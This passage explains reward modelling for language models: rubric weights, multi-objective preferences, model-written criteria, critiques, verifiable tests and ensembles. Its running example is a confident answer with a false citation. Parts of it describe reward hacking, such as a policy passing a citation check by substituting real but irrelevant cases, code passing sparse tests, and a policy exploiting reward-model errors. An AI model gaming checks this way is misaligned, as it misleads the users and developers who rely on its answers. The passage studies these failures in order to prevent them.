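A rubric breaks the judgement into questions, such as whether the citations are sound and whether the answer is clear. People or an AI grader score the answer on each question, and the developer combines the scores. Multi-attribute reward models do much the same with learned scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. If the developer combines the scores in a weighted sum, the result is a single score again. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that such systems therefore still can't represent cycles. However, a developer can see how an answer scored on each criterion and change the weights.

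Suppose a grader scores two legal answers for usefulness and accuracy, each out of ten. The confident answer gets 10 for usefulness and the cautious one gets 5. The grader thinks the confident answer's citation is 90% likely to be sound, so the confident answer gets 9 for accuracy and the cautious one gets 10. If accuracy has weight $w$ and usefulness has weight $1-w$, the confident answer scores $10-w$ overall and the cautious one scores $5+5w$. The confident answer scores higher whenever $w$ is below 5/6.

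If the grader had looked up the citation and found it false, the accuracy mark would have been 0, and the confident answer would have won only for $w$ below 1/3. Without that check, the confident answer also wins for any weight between 1/3 and 5/6, even though it is wrong and the rubric includes accuracy. An accuracy criterion therefore helps only if someone or something checks accuracy.

Somebody also has to choose the weights. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, try to avoid hiding this choice inside the score. They drop the completeness axiom, so raters can prefer either option, call the two equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in a different respect.

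Their model gives each option a separate utility for each objective and turns the differences into probabilities for the four answers. A preference for an option becomes more likely as the total difference in its favour grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the objectives conflict more strongly. In one setting with two objectives, the sensitivity to conflict is 1, the constant for "equal" is 0.5 and the constant for "incomparable" is 0. If one car journey is then 3 points better for speed and 2 points better for safety, the model gives a 76% chance that the rater prefers it. If it is 3 points better for speed but 2 points worse for safety, the model gives a 90% chance that the rater answers "incomparable".

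Training can then produce a range of policies, with no policy better than another on every objective, and leave the final choice to a person. But this makes the learning problem harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the behaviour they want has a convex loss, so a fitting procedure can get stuck at a poor solution. The engineer also has to know the number of objectives beforehand and explain them to the raters.

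They acknowledge that a rater may find two options incomparable because information is missing, but they analyze only conflicts between objectives. A rater who can't tell whether a citation is real might well choose "incomparable", and the model would represent that choice as a conflict between objectives.

### Letting a model propose the criteria

A language model can write the criteria in place of engineers. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and group the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. An AI judge then compared options on each dimension. For each dimension, the researchers found the direction in a 4,096-number representation that best matched the judge's verdicts. To learn a person's preferences, they estimated one weight for each of these directions and ignored the rest of the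 representation.

Replacing 4,096 features with 10 addresses the problem of having too little data, since each participant made only 20 choices. In the linear theory described earlier, the error depends on the number of features divided by the number of comparisons. The replacement lowers this ratio from about 205 to 0.5.

The researchers tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Using the named directions instead of ten random ones raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. Random directions are an easy baseline, but the named ones also did at least about as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most.

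Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could correct it. For dilemmas, these corrections raised prediction accuracy by a further 4.5 points when people could keep or remove an inference, and by 2.3 points when they could adjust its strength. For films, only adjusting the strength helped, by 2.6 points. In every case, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, including the case where the corrections didn't make predictions more accurate. People's approval of a description of their preferences is therefore weak evidence that the description is right.

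The results are less promising for chatbot responses, which the researchers analysed without a human experiment. Fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% for ten dimensions in the other two domains. Some of the remaining 94% may come from differences in topic that don't affect quality, so the figure doesn't show that the dimensions miss most of what people value. But a quality outside these dimensions can't affect the learned score, and it is much easier to see in a text whether it is concise or well structured than whether a court case exists.

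### Written critiques

Raters can also supply criteria by explaining their choices. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding the right choice, whatever the critique says. In one example about the French Revolution, the model chose the right answer because of its structure and called both answers factually correct, but the human critic had rejected the other answer for historical errors.

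By the researchers' measure, a correct choice came with a flawed critique in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller reward model. A model guessing between two verdicts can be right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for critiques that made the same main points as a human critique. Another AI model judged whether the points matched, and its judgements agreed with hand labels on 42 of 49 test samples. After about 70 training steps, two reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters chose more accurately with the bonus than without it. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for comparisons without one.

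Critiques give the learner much more information than a choice alone. A rater who writes "this case does not exist" reveals both what they know and why they chose as they did. But a rater who trusted the citation would write a critique praising it. A reward model that detected the false citation and chose the cautious answer would then get no reward, because its choice differed from the human label. The method trains the model to share the rater's reasons, including mistaken ones.

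### Replacing the rater with a test

Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the response, as is possible for arithmetic and code. The same response gets the same result every time, which removes the problem of unstable choices. The program can check millions of responses and use facts that a rater wouldn't have time to look up.

Wang and colleagues found that models rarely reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning in mathematics, unlike in judging pairs of responses, because a mathematics problem has so many possible wrong answers. Developers often remove multiple-choice problems or rewrite them to require a written answer, since a guess is more likely to succeed when the choices are listed.

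Many long answers are partly checkable, so it is hard to estimate what percentage of tasks the tests leave out. A program can compare a memo's citations with a database of cases but can't settle whether the argument is persuasive. Wang and colleagues give role-play and social intelligence as examples of tasks that rule-based checks can't cover. Developers can still use "verifiable" rewards to train reward models for these tasks, as in the critique experiment, but the program verifies only that the model made the same choice as the rater.

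Even in programming, tests show only part of a program's behavior. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass all of 34 randomly chosen tests about 71% of the time, and so get the same score as a perfect program. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, training on two simple tests didn't make programs more correct.

The same can happen with citations. Suppose half of a policy's confident answers cite a sound case, 40% cite a case that doesn't exist and 10% cite a real case that the court decided differently. A database lookup catches the invented cases, and 83% of the answers that pass are sound. But the policy can also raise its pass rate by replacing each invented case with a real, irrelevant one. Every answer would then pass, only half would be sound, and the average value would be −0.5, the same as before the test. A further test could compare each case with the answer's description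 of it, though that usually takes a reader.

### Restraining the search

Developers can also accept that the learned score contains errors and try to stop the policy from exploiting them, usually with a KL penalty. Munos and colleagues use this penalty in Nash learning too, since a preference model may be more accurate for responses like those in its training data. But the penalty can also discourage good responses that are far from what the starting model would produce, as the earlier story-writing experiment showed.

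An ensemble is meant to restrain the policy only where the score is uncertain. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of too little data. The developer then trains the policy to maximise the lowest of their scores, or a lower confidence bound such as the average minus one standard deviation. This is a practical version of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analysed for linear rewards.

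The table illustrates the idea with invented scores from five reward models for three answers. The memo padded with docket numbers is unlike anything in the comparison data, while the confident answer resembles many answers that trusting raters liked.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Padded memo | 3, 3, 2, −1, −2 | 1.0 | −2 | −2 |
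| Confident, false citation | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −2 |

Maximising the lowest score, or the average minus one standard deviation, rules out the padded memo that maximising the average selects. Both methods work only if the reward models make different mistakes, which isn't guaranteed when they share training data and often an underlying language model.

Both cautious rules then select the false citation. The five reward models agree about it because they all learned from raters who trusted it.
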